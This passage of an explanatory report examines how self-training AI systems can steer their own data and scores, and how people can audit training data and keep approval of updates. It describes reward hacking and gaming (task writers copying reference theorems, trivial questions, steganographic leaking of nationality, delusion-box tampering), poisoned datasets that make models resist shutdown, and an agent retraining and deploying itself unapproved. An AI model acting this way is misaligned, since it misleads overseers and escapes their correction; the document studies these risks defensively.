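Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly on topic A and 60% on topic B, and a program scores it on questions that the model selects. If the model selects equally from both topics, it scores 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 60 = 77.5%. If it selects only topic A, it scores 95% without learning anything. To score 95% on the even mix, it would have to raise its accuracy on topic B by 35 points.

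If a is the share of questions from topic A, the score is 60 + 35a, so moving ten percentage points of the selection from B to A adds 3.5 points. Any procedure that adjusts the selection to raise the score will push topic B out. If the model also trains on what it selects, the gap between the topics may widen. Suppose accuracy rises to 97% on topic A and falls to 50% on topic B for lack of practice. With only topic A selected, the score is 97%, while the result on an even mix has dropped to 73.5%.

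The retailer's loop avoids this problem because the model can't select its 500 test questions. The loop would be less safe if the company scored the model by customers' average rating. A version that handled refund disputes badly might lead customers with disputes to phone instead, and the average rating would rise once they had left.

### Better predictions or easier data

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study cases in which an algorithm's behaviour changes the distribution of its inputs. Their main example is a news site whose software earns a high score by predicting clicks accurately. The software can raise its score by improving its predictions or by showing articles that drive away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Such shifts aren't always bad. A collision alarm is meant to prevent crashes, and doing so changes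 its data.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would raise performance. The incentive is "revealed" to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance. Otherwise it is "hidden". In the two-topic example, the arithmetic is enough to show that the incentive is present. Whether it is revealed depends on the training procedure, and Krueger and colleagues built two small tests to check this.

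In the first test, a learner guesses two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors, so the natural guess is zero for both. But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, guessing zero for both gives an average loss of 2 per step. Always guessing zero for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second reduces the average loss to about 1.25, all of it from the second number.

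Ordinary gradient descent did not learn this trick, so it passed the test. Each update reduces only the current step's loss, and moving the guess away from zero raises that loss. The benefit comes one step later. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A learner whose guess is above 0.5 gets easier numbers, so it scores better and is copied. With large populations, this procedure often failed the test, although learners were scored the same way as before.

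In the second test, the learner plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more now, but cooperating earns a full point more at the next step. A learner that optimises only the present reward should defect, and the basic algorithm did. Population-based training often produced cooperation. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, often did too, even with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. The learner usually repeated its last move, so most of its cooperative moves followed another cooperative move, when rewards were higher. The algorithm then credited those rewards to the current move rather than the previous one. Giving future rewards no weight is therefore not always enough to keep the incentive hidden.

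On a simulated news site, the outer loop improved accuracy faster and also changed the readership and its interests faster. The simulation already included some change, so the finding is only that the outer loop increased it. The increase appeared only in learners with accuracy above 60%, so a developer who tested a weak system might miss an effect that a stronger version would show.

### What plain retraining settles on

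Many systems have no such outer loop and simply retrain on whatever data the last version brought about. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analyse this case. If D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using a model with weights θ, and ℓ is the loss on an example Z, the "performative risk" is

PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)} ℓ(Z; θ)

This is the model's average loss on the data it helps to create. Retraining instead takes the last version's data as given:

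θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ_t)} ℓ(Z; θ)

A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is already the best model for the data it creates. An optimum is a model with the lowest performative risk, which is its expected loss on the data it creates. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two can differ, using a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. A feature X is either 1 or −1. The model forecasts that heads has probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX. The stable point is θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimum is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

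With μ and ε both at 0.2, retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches 0.25. The optimum is 0.333.

| When X = 1 | Stable point | Optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast probability of heads | 75% | 83.3% |
| True probability of heads | 75% | 76.7% |
| Average squared error | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

At the optimum, the forecast overstates the chance of heads. The exaggeration makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which lowers the loss by more than the error raises it. In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call lowering the loss by predicting more accurately "learning", and lowering it by making the outcome easier to predict "steering". In the coin example, plain retraining learns but does not steer.

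Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl) and the data don't react too strongly to the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. The loss of a large neural network is not convex, so the guarantee doesn't cover such networks. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to any online algorithm with sublinear regret, meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

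Stability also doesn't guarantee quality. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where methods that look for a stable point converge to the one with the highest performative risk. A model that selects only data on topic A could also be stable. Each round would confirm that it is accurate on the data it selected, but it would stay poor at topic B.

### Tampering with what the score sees

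*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers agents with complete control over their inputs through a "delusion box", which can replace an agent's observations before they reach it. An agent that maximises reward would program the box to show the highest reward. If its average reward without the box were half the maximum, it would do this whenever it was more than two-thirds sure that the box existed, and possibly when it was less sure. An agent that maximises correct predictions would have the box produce a predictable sequence, much as the two-topic model selects only topic A.

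The exception was an agent that maximises what it learns about its environment. It would not use the box consistently, because it would learn little about the world outside from observations it had written itself. These are informal arguments about ideal agents with unlimited computing power, so they describe the behaviour an objective favours, not what a trained model does.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function (the program that calculates the reward) from tampering with its inputs. Its example of input tampering is a simulated agent that earns reward for bringing diamonds to a goal area but can also, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to its camera.

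Their causal diagram for this case has two routes from the agent's action to its reward. On the intended route, the action affects the state of the world, the state affects the observation, and the observation affects the reward. The agent moves a diamond, the camera records it, and the reward rises. On the other route, the action affects the relation between state and observation, which determines what the camera shows for a given state. The picture on the lens changes this relation, so the reward rises although no diamond has moved.

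In the two-topic example, the state is the model's ability, the observation is its marked answers, and the relation between them is the mix of questions. The model can raise its score by studying topic B, which improves its ability, or by dropping topic B, which changes the mix of questions.

A diagram like this can rule out an incentive but can't prove one. If no chain of arrows leads from the model's choices through the mix to the score, the model can't gain by changing the mix. If there is such a chain, the gain may still be zero. For example, a model with 80% accuracy on both topics would score 80% on any mix.

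### Reward, training and intention

"The system has a reason to steer its inputs" can mean that steering raises its score, that training produces a policy that steers, or that the system intends to steer. Each claim needs different evidence.

Comparing scores with and without steering can establish that a score rewards it. The two-topic arithmetic, the coin and the tests by Krueger and colleagues all make this comparison. It has to be repeated for each reward, because rewards can differ even in the direction of steering they favour. Absolute Zero's learnability reward would favour topic B, since a typical question there would earn 0.40 and one on topic A only 0.05. The reward in R-Zero, another self-play system, would also favour topic B. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes that reward as driven purely by the solver's uncertainty. According to *Skill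 Self-Play* (2026), rewards for difficulty frequently lead the task writer to produce badly posed or unsolvable tasks, which look difficult because the solver fails. Its remedy is a filter that withholds the reward from unsound tasks.

An experiment needs a comparison to show that training produces a steering policy, because a narrower range of data is not enough evidence. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that a model writing its own tasks can drift towards familiar, tidy ones because it samples the tasks it already gives high probability. This would happen even if the score did not favor such tasks.

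*CompassPlay* (2026) offers the clearest comparison with language models. It rewards a task writer for tasks that would move the solver's weights in the same direction as a reference problem would. In an experiment on proving theorems, the reference was the proof of a known theorem. The task writer saw that theorem in its prompt, so it could earn a high reward by repeating it with the names changed. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible tasks were near-copies. Under a reward for difficulty, the share had fallen below 1% by the 40th round. Each reward was tested in one run, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

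*SPELL* (2025) reports a case closer to the two-topic example. In exploratory experiments without a curriculum or a memory of past questions, the question-writing role tended to repeat trivial questions about the same document, which raised the answering role's success rate.

Saying that a system intends to steer its inputs is a stronger claim than either of these. It requires evidence that the system represents the link between its selections and its score, and that it selects differently when the link is removed. A researcher could truthfully tell a model that its score will now come from a fixed test, then check whether its selections change before any further training. Steering alone is not such evidence, because it can occur without a plan. In the first test by Krueger and colleagues, the outer loop produced steering even though the part of the learner that makes the guesses consists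 of only two numbers, which can't contain a plan.

Many agents in BaitBench recognised a shortcut, which comes closer to intention, but they were gaming a test that other people had set. A model that acted strategically during training might also steer its data deliberately, but none of the steering described here requires a model to do so.

### How much of this applies to current loops

Sceptics can fairly object that most current loops optimise one round at a time. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), for example, the latest solver stays fixed while it attempts each new task eight times, and the task writer's reward depends on the success rate. The task writer gets no reward for its effect on later solvers, so if it wrote poor tasks now to make the solver easier to challenge next month, training would not credit it with the later gain.

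The coin example supports this view, since retraining one round at a time settled on accurate forecasts. So does *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a training method to prevent multi-step reward hacking but describes the method as probably unnecessary for current systems.

The objection is convincing for plans that take several rounds to increase reward, but steering can also increase reward within a single round. The copied theorems received their reward in the round that produced them, and dropping topic B raises the score immediately.

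Developers can also add an outer loop without thinking of it as one. Suppose a company trains 20 equally able versions of the two-topic model, which happen to select between 40% and 60% of their questions from topic A. Their scores range from 74% to 81%. If the company keeps the version with the highest score and repeats the process, it favours topic A in every generation, although no version was trained to do so. The same could happen in System M, whose fixed controller would come from an outer search.

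### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to score the system on data it can't select. If the test has a fixed, even mix of topics, the system can't raise its score by dropping topic B. But someone has to build the test and keep it up to date, and the score won't reflect any learning the test doesn't measure. An easier alternative is to keep the questions the system selects but give each topic a fixed weight in the score. This fails if the system selects too few questions on one topic. If its accuracy on topic B is 60%, an estimate based on 20 questions has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

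*CompassPlay* applied the first idea to training as well as testing. In its coding experiment, the reference was a fixed set of 32 maths problems that the task writer never saw. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of the other methods.

| How the task writer learns | Coding | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Model before self-play | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| No reward for writing tasks | 55.0% | 48.0% |
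| Reward for difficulty | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Reward for matching the hidden reference set | 58.4% | 50.4% |

The restriction improved learning here, but it required extra computing and a set of problems with known solutions. It also gives whoever picks the 32 problems considerable influence over what the model studies. In the theorem experiment, the task writer could see the reference, so tasks that shared many words with the reference earned a smaller reward.

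Short horizons are meant to discourage steering for the sake of later reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow. The method of Farquhar and colleagues credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be. They tried this on a model that wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote the code. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. With the short horizon, it did not learn this, and its code did better on held-out tests even though its measured reward was lower.

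The drawback is that the model can't learn a strategy whose value the overseer fails to foresee. In data selection, an example that becomes useful only five rounds later would get no extra reward unless the overseer predicted this. Letting the overseer wait for the results would remove the protection. The method also doesn't help when the bad choice is rewarded immediately, as in the two-topic example.

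Krueger and colleagues tried rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that if one learner made its data easier, the next one would get the benefit. This nearly eliminated steering in most versions of their small tests but did not work well in the simulated news site.

A developer can also keep the selector outside the trained model, as a fixed program or a separate model that never learns from the score. Training then can't push the selector towards easy data, but the selector also can't adapt as the model improves. In the row without a reward for the task writer, the model scored 1.9 points lower in coding than with the difficulty reward, and the same in maths. This is only a rough guide to the effect of a fixed selector, because it comes from a single run and the task writer shared its weights with the solver, so it still changed during training. A fixed selector might lower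 scores more.

A model that learns from a fixed selector's choices can also exploit that selector. In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, one model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, and a second model with fixed weights decided whether to approve the loans. The first model was rewarded based on those decisions. It learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the second model's decisions came to depend on nationality. The retailer's model could similarly learn to write replies that a fixed selector picks, whether or not they help the customer.

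## How can people check data that a system chose?

The best time to deal with bad training data is before a model trains on it, and most checks at that stage need a data manifest, a record of what went into the run. A useful manifest lists each example's source, what wrote it, what selected it, its score, and a hash, which is a short code calculated from the text. Changing one character in the text changes the hash, so an engineer can later confirm that a file is the one the model trained on.

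Such records take little work to keep if software writes them automatically. After every attempt in Curation-Bench, Kang and colleagues' software saves the selection script, the manifest, the contamination check result, the training output and the scores.

Companies can get facts about their training data wrong even when they have no reason to mislead anyone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the company had trained on only the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark. Anthropic corrected this to say that it had also trained on the public test set. The company replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with scores on puzzles it had kept out of training.

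If the manifest also lists rejected examples, an engineer can check the mix of topics without reading the examples. In the retailer's case, a random selection of 2,000 conversations would typically contain 400 refund disputes, give or take about 18. A count by topic would show that the model had selected only 40.

Where nobody recorded which text a model wrote, software can only estimate it. SynthSentry, the tool by Myakala and colleagues, measures how varied a batch's vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases run out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. It combines these measurements, written as a list f, into a score:

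s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here μ is the average of the same measurements in text from before language models were common, and Σ describes how those measurements vary together. A high score means the batch is unusual for human text. A simple method for setting the cut-off flagged human text four times as often as intended, and a more careful method brought the rate close to the target. The tests were small, covered only English, and assumed nobody was trying to evade the tool. The tool would also be of limited use to the retailer, which knows its model wrote the replies but needs to know which version did.

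### Duplicates and classifiers

Hashes find exact copies, and programs that look for long shared strings of words find close ones. These checks can catch leaked test questions or a known harmful dataset that turns up again, but not new data with the same effect. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 small datasets that change how a model behaves on unrelated requests. Some make the model resist being shut down, and many look like ordinary training material. In pairs of datasets made by the same method for the same effect, fewer than 0.5% of the rows in one had a near copy in the other, except with one variant of one method.

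A content classifier scores each example for properties such as violence or insecure code. Suppose a million examples include 250 bad ones, and the classifier flags 95% of the bad ones and 1% of the good ones. It then flags about 238 bad examples and 9,998 good ones. Deleting everything it flags would remove only 1% of the good examples, but that 1% could include most of the examples on some sensitive topic. If people review the flagged examples instead, they have to read about 10,200 to find the 238 bad ones.

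Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 mentions both deduplication and classification. Its short section on training data gives no error rates for either, so outsiders can't do this calculation for a real model.

### What a random sample finds

Random sampling can find problems that nobody built a classifier for. If 250 of a million examples are bad and a reviewer reads 10,000 chosen at random, each bad example has a 1% chance of being in the sample. The chance of missing all 250 is about 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8%, so the sample has about a 92% chance of containing at least one.

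Reading the sample takes 83 hours at 30 seconds per example. On average, it contains only 2.5 of the roughly 250 bad examples. The rest stay in the training set unless the reviewer works out what the bad examples have in common and searches for more.

The figure of 92% also assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad example. If the reviewer recognises only a share r of them, the chance of finding at least one is

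1 − (1 − 0.01r)²⁵⁰

| Share of bad examples that the reviewer recognises | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 1% | 2% |

Ye and colleagues tested how well experts recognise risky data. They showed 21 machine-learning researchers examples from 64 of the team's datasets and asked them to choose which of eight behaviours each dataset would cause. Many of the datasets cause several behaviours, so a random guess would be right half the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time.

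GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, was right 86% of the time, but it named the behaviour that a dataset was built to cause in only 57% of trials. Most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets cause. Always giving that answer would have been slightly more accurate than the human experts were. Ye and colleagues had searched for datasets whose effects are hard to predict, so the effects of ordinary data may be easier to recognise.

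The sampling formula also assumes that each example is either good or bad. Qureshi (2026) interviewed the researcher Owain Evans about an experiment in which a model was trained on harmless facts about a person whose tastes, such as a favourite soup or composer, matched Adolf Hitler's. The model began to identify as Hitler. A reviewer could approve each fact separately, because the harm came from the combination. The lists of numbers in subliminal learning are harder to judge, because a reviewer can't see any meaning even in the whole set.

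### Predicting a change in character

Some methods look at how a model processes the data instead of what the text says. Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations. A persona vector is a direction in these activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a way to screen data with such vectors in 2025:

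1. Run the model with instructions that bring out the trait, then with instructions that suppress it. The difference between the average activations is the persona vector v.
2. Give the model a training prompt x with the answer y from the dataset, and record its activations a(x, y).
3. Have the model write its own answer y′ to the same prompt, and record a(x, y′).
4. Calculate vᵀ[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)].

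A positive result means the answer in the dataset has more of the trait than the model's own answer, so training on it should strengthen the trait. The average over a dataset predicts the overall shift, and people can use the individual scores to choose which examples to remove.

For example, a model might have only two activations, with v = (0.6, 0.8). If the dataset's answer gives (2, 3) and the model's own gives (1, 1), the score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. If the model's own answer also gives (2, 3), the score is zero. The dataset's answer may be just as sycophantic, but the model already writes that way, so it has little to learn.

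Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested this score in *Concept Influence* on four datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as harmful medical advice. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model, and had another model rate how "evil" its answers were. This worked well when the bad examples resembled the behaviour they were testing for, but was less reliable for maths problems with wrong solutions. A version that omits step 3, and so needs less computation, sometimes failed completely on the maths problems.

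The version that needs less compute did best on a real collection of conversations written by people. Training on the whole collection raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of the data that the method rated safest raised the instruction score to the same 67, but the "evil" score only to 0.8. The safety gain is small in absolute terms.

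*DataShield* (2026) replaces the model's own answer with the activations at the end of the prompt, so the model doesn't have to generate one. Training on the 1,000 examples that this method ranked as riskiest made two models much easier to trick into harmful answers, while filtering those examples out preserved their safety.

Persona vectors can only detect traits that someone thought to look for. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight traits to screen two kinds of text designed to teach a model false facts. Only sycophancy distinguished the two kinds for every fact, and the paper warns that sycophancy is hard to interpret as a sign of misalignment. It adds that this screening can't flag a dataset that causes an unforeseen problem, which is the most important case in practice.

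The effect of a dataset also depends on how the developer trains on it. In an experiment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), training a small add-on to a model with 32 billion weights on insecure code moved the model towards a misaligned persona, but training all the weights on the same data did not. A score based only on the data and the original model would be the same in both cases.

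*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find traits in training data that nobody listed beforehand. A sparse autoencoder separates a model's activations into features, many of which match concepts that people recognise. Statistical tests then pick out the features that differ most between preferred and rejected answers in the data, and a person decides which of them the model should not learn. The team found that Dolci, a widely used public dataset, made a model easier to talk out of its safety rules. A person still has to recognise a problem in the list of concepts, but reading the list is much easier than reading the whole dataset.

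A developer can also train a small model on the data and check whether it changes. Ye and colleagues found their datasets by using a model with 1.7 billion weights, and 72% of them also affected all five other models tested, which had 1 to 14 billion weights. Of the datasets whose effect all three of their AI auditors missed, 53% affected all five. A change in a small model is therefore a useful warning. It is less certain that data with no effect on a small model will have no effect on a larger one, because the study doesn't show how often that prediction would be wrong.

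### Tracing a behaviour to its examples

When a trained model behaves badly, an engineer may want to know which examples caused it. Influence functions estimate how a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more:

I(z, φ) = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here z is the training example, θ the trained weights, L the loss, and φ a measure of the behaviour, such as the probability of refusing a refund. H, the Hessian, is a matrix that describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. The gradient ∇L measures how the loss on the example changes as the weights change. Multiplying it by −H⁻¹ gives how far the example would move the weights, and multiplying by ∇φ converts that movement into a change in behaviour.

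A model with a single weight illustrates how accurate the estimate is. Suppose it learns the average θ of ten numbers z by minimising the mean of ½(θ − z)², and the average is 5. The Hessian is 1, so the influence of the number 9 on θ is 9 − 5 = 4. Each number has a tenth of the total weight, so the formula predicts that deleting the 9 lowers the average by 0.4. The true average of the other nine is 41/9, or about 4.56, a fall of about 0.44. The estimate is close here, but the loss of a large network is much less regular.

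The amount of computation is a bigger obstacle. For a model with 7 billion weights, the full Hessian would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers approximate it. Even then, Kowal and colleagues needed 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples with influence functions, not counting the time to prepare the inverse Hessian. The persona-vector score took 142 seconds and its faster version took 57. At these rates, scoring a million examples would take 13 days with influence functions, 39 hours with the persona-vector score and 16 hours with the faster version. For the retailer's 2,000 conversations, influence functions would take under 40 minutes, plus the preparation.

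Influence functions also tend to pick examples that share surface features with the question. In one test, a model gave violent advice about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. The method rated examples about topics such as legal terms and tax relief as most influential. Kowal and colleagues got more relevant results by using activation along a persona vector as φ. Their version removed harmful data better than standard influence functions in all four test datasets, with about the same amount of computation.

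In a self-training loop, tracing a model's behavior back to its training data may end at a reply that an earlier version wrote. To find out why that version wrote it, an engineer would have to repeat the trace with that version's weights and training data, which is possible only if the company kept both. If the model edited its weights directly, there are no training examples to trace the change to.

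### Comparing the old model with the new one

Testing a model before and after an update can reveal a change in its performance, whatever the cause. Giving both versions the same questions makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the retailer's old model answers 450 of its 500 test questions correctly and the new one answers 430. If the company treated these results as two separate samples, the difference would be 1.95 standard errors, just below the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance.

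A paired test uses only the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong. If the new version missed 30 questions that the old one got right, and got 10 right that the old one missed, the difference is (30 − 10)/√(30 + 10), or about 3.2 standard errors. An engineer can also read the 30 newly missed questions to see whether they have something in common. Two versions with the same total score can differ on many questions, so the company should check the newly missed ones even when the score hasn't changed.

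Testing each new version only against last week's would miss slow drift. A loss of half a point per week is too small to detect with 500 questions, but it adds up to ten points after 20 weeks. Also comparing each new version with a fixed older one would reveal the loss.

Ye and colleagues report that a business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7 increased the model's dishonesty, which people discovered only after its release. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward*, Anthropic then dropped a training component that covered business skills and robustness against adversarial agents. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 but somewhat more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The company's safeguards closed this gap in practice.

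*Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the system card, says that removing the training probably caused the second change. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in other ways. To confirm it, the company would have to train two versions that differ only in whether they had this training.

Engineers can also compare the two versions' activations, which might reveal a change that the test questions miss. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that a full persona-vector audit takes about 13 hours on one chip per trait, which is a long time for a model that changes every week. Its quicker screen scores the model's ordinary answers to 20 to 40 prompts. The screen matched the full audit's classification for 92.5% of traits in one model and 88.5% in another. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the choice of comparison model also affects what engineers can learn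 from activations.

### Proving what a model trained on

A regulator or customer may not want to trust a company's manifest. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a protocol by which a developer can convince an outside verifier:

1. The developer hashes every example and combines the hashes with a random number to make a seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing any example changes both.
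2. The developer trains the model and saves its weights at regular intervals.
3. The verifier receives the data, the code and all the saved weights, and confirms that the seed matches the data.
4. The verifier checks whether each saved version has just learned the examples that should have come immediately before it.
5. The verifier retrains any suspicious stretch and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

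Step 4 works because a model briefly becomes better at predicting an example it has just seen. For an example d and saved weights W, the protocol measures

M(d, W) = (average loss on unseen examples) − (loss on d)

If the average loss on unseen examples is 3.2 and the loss on d is 3.0, M is 0.2. M jumps after the model trains on d, then gradually falls. If the verifier tests 1% of the examples, it uses about 1.3% as much computing as the original training run, not counting the retraining in step 5.

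Choi and colleagues tested the protocol on language models with up to 1 billion weights. It detected records that joined two training runs, records with made-up weights in the middle, and records that claimed more data than the developer had used. Secretly added data passes step 4, because the verifier can't test examples it doesn't know about. But when the team added 5% unreported computer code to one stretch of training, retraining that stretch revealed it.

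The protocol can still miss small edits to the weights or a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches of training, so it would probably miss 250 planted documents. It also requires the developer to finalize the data before training starts, so it doesn't work for reinforcement learning or for systems such as Absolute Zero that write tasks as they train. Choi and colleagues describe a variant for data that arrives in large batches, with a new seed for each batch. This variant might suit the retailer's model, which selects its conversations before the Sunday update.

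The protocol could serve a government agency, an independent auditor, or countries that don't trust each other's claims about military AI. Each would need hardware that can repeat parts of the training run, and the developer would have to share confidential data and weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests a way to avoid giving the verifier those files. The verifier would receive only hashes, and the checks on the real files would run on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection or permanent storage. Even a perfect proof would establish only which data the model trained on, so the verifier would still need other methods to judge whether the data was safe.

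### Who does the checking

Many of these checks use an AI model as a judge. Suppose the model that selects the data and the model that audits it each miss 10% of bad examples. Of 250 bad examples, 25 get past the selector. If the auditor's mistakes are independent of the selector's, 2 or 3 of those remain after the audit. If the auditor is the same model with the same instructions, it may well miss all 25.

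The best evidence on shared mistakes comes from Ye and colleagues, who used Google's Gemma model as the judge while searching for datasets. Three OpenAI models not used in the search then tried to pick each dataset's target behaviour from a list. On 20% of the datasets, all three failed. If their mistakes were independent, each model would have to fail on about 58% of the datasets to produce this overlap. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 43% of the datasets in the study with human researchers, and three independent auditors with that failure rate would all fail on only about 8%.

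The comparison is rough, because Ye and colleagues chose the datasets for the human study separately. The auditors also sometimes named another behaviour that the dataset does cause, which slightly inflates the 20%. Shared failures don't prove that the models reason alike, since some datasets may be hard for anyone. The human researchers also did worse on the datasets that the AI auditors found hard. Their accuracy fell from 24 percentage points above chance to 5, so adding a human reviewer may help less than one would hope.

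Using a different judge can still help. Of the 9,119 candidate datasets from the search, 28% counted as producing the behaviour when Gemma judged the trained model, but not when Claude Opus 4.8 did.

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Opus 4.8 itself, with some outside testers. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the AI evaluators come largely from the same model family as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It offers no measurement of this, but a company could measure how often its evaluators miss the same faults. If engineers plant 100 faulty examples and two auditors who make independent mistakes each miss 20, about 4 examples would get past both. If the number is close to 20, the second auditor catches almost nothing that the first misses. This test covers only the kinds of fault that engineers know how to plant. Engineers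 also must not train the selector on the auditors' verdicts, because it could learn what the auditors miss.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data manifest | Wrong sources, shifts in the mix, reporting mistakes | False entries, harm in approved data | Storage and a little software |
| Duplicate and contamination checks | Copies and leaked test questions | Reworded copies, new harmful data | Little computing |
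| Content classifier | Known kinds of bad content | Harm with no visible sign | Many false alarms to review |
| Human review of a sample | Common or obvious faults, including unexpected ones | Rare faults, harm spread over many examples | 83 hours for 10,000 examples at 30 seconds each |
| Persona vectors | Shifts towards traits chosen in advance | Unforeseen traits, effects of the training method | 142 seconds per 1,000 examples in one test |
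| Concept comparison | Unlisted traits that separate preferred from rejected answers | Problems that the reader doesn't recognise | Needs paired answers and a person to read the list |
| Trial training | Effects that appear in a small model and that someone tests for | Effects that appear only in larger models | A small training run and tests for each dataset |
| Influence functions | Examples behind a known behaviour | Behaviour that nobody noticed, causes in earlier rounds | 1,161 seconds per 1,000 examples in the same test, plus preparing the Hessian |
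| Paired tests of old and new models | Changes on the tested questions, whatever their cause | Changes that the questions don't cover | Running both versions and maintaining the tests |
| Proof of training data | False records and large omissions | Small additions, small weight edits, reinforcement learning | About 1.3% of training compute, plus retraining and access to confidential files |

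## Which limits and approvals keep the decision with people?

An audit of training data helps only if someone can stop the update when the audit finds a problem. The main way to ensure this is to separate four rights: proposing training data, training on it, evaluating the result and deploying it. No single system should hold all four. The agent in Irregular's kelp experiment could choose data, retrain the shared model and deploy it without anyone else's approval. Accountants apply the same principle when they require one employee to order goods and another to approve the payment.

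### Splitting up the retailer's update

At the moment, the retailer's model selects and labels the conversations, and one scheduled program trains, tests and releases the new version. The company could divide the work as follows:

1. The model writes its 2,000 proposed conversations to a folder. Its account can't start a training run.
2. A training program checks the proposal against written limits, fine-tunes a copy of the model, and saves the new weights with their hash. The service that answers customers can't load weights from this storage.
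3. An evaluation program, which can read the new weights but not change them, runs the 500 test questions and sends the results to an engineer.
4. The engineer approves or rejects the version. The deployment program accepts only weights whose hash matches both the test report and her approval.

The last check stops an untested version from going live in place of the one that passed. The arrangement fails if one account can change the others' permissions, because an agent with an administrator's password in effect holds all four rights.

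The test report also needs a limit, because a model that received a list of the questions it had missed could select training conversations to match them. Reporting only "pass" or "fail" reveals at most one bit per update, or 52 bits a year with weekly updates.

In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a partial version of this split. Their agent rewrote the software around a coding model, such as its tools and stored notes. The agent could not change the test program or the model's settings, so it couldn't raise its score by switching off the test or swapping in a stronger model. Ten rounds of edits over about 32 hours raised the success rate on 89 command-line tasks from 69.7% to 77.0%.

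The restrictions clearly still allowed improvement, but the final score came from the same 89 tasks on which the agent had already seen results. On 500 other programming problems, the gain was only 0.4 points. A system can adapt to a test even when it can't change it. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout, and no person approved the edits.

### Approved sources and caps

A list of approved sources is the simplest limit on a proposal. The retailer already allows only its own conversations, and it could also cap each customer at three of the 2,000. An attacker who sent 250 messages from one account could then get at most three into the training set, though an attacker with 100 accounts could still get all 250 in.

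OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company's most advanced models should train without live internet access. The rule is meant to contain the models, but it would probably also keep them from collecting new web data during training.

The retailer also needs limits on the mix of topics, since an approved source can still yield a lopsided training set. Suppose each topic's share of the training set must be between half and twice its share of the week's conversations. Refund disputes make up 20% of the week's conversations, so the model would have to select between 200 and 800 refund disputes. If it selected its usual 40, the program would reject the training set before training began.

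A different kind of cap limits how far one update can move the weights:

‖θ_{t+1} − θ_t‖ ≤ δ

Capping the change in the weights at δ per weekly update doesn't prevent slow drift. After 52 updates, the weights could be 52δ from where they started if every update pushed in the same direction, or about 7δ if the directions were random. The company therefore needs a second cap on the distance from a fixed version that people have examined thoroughly.

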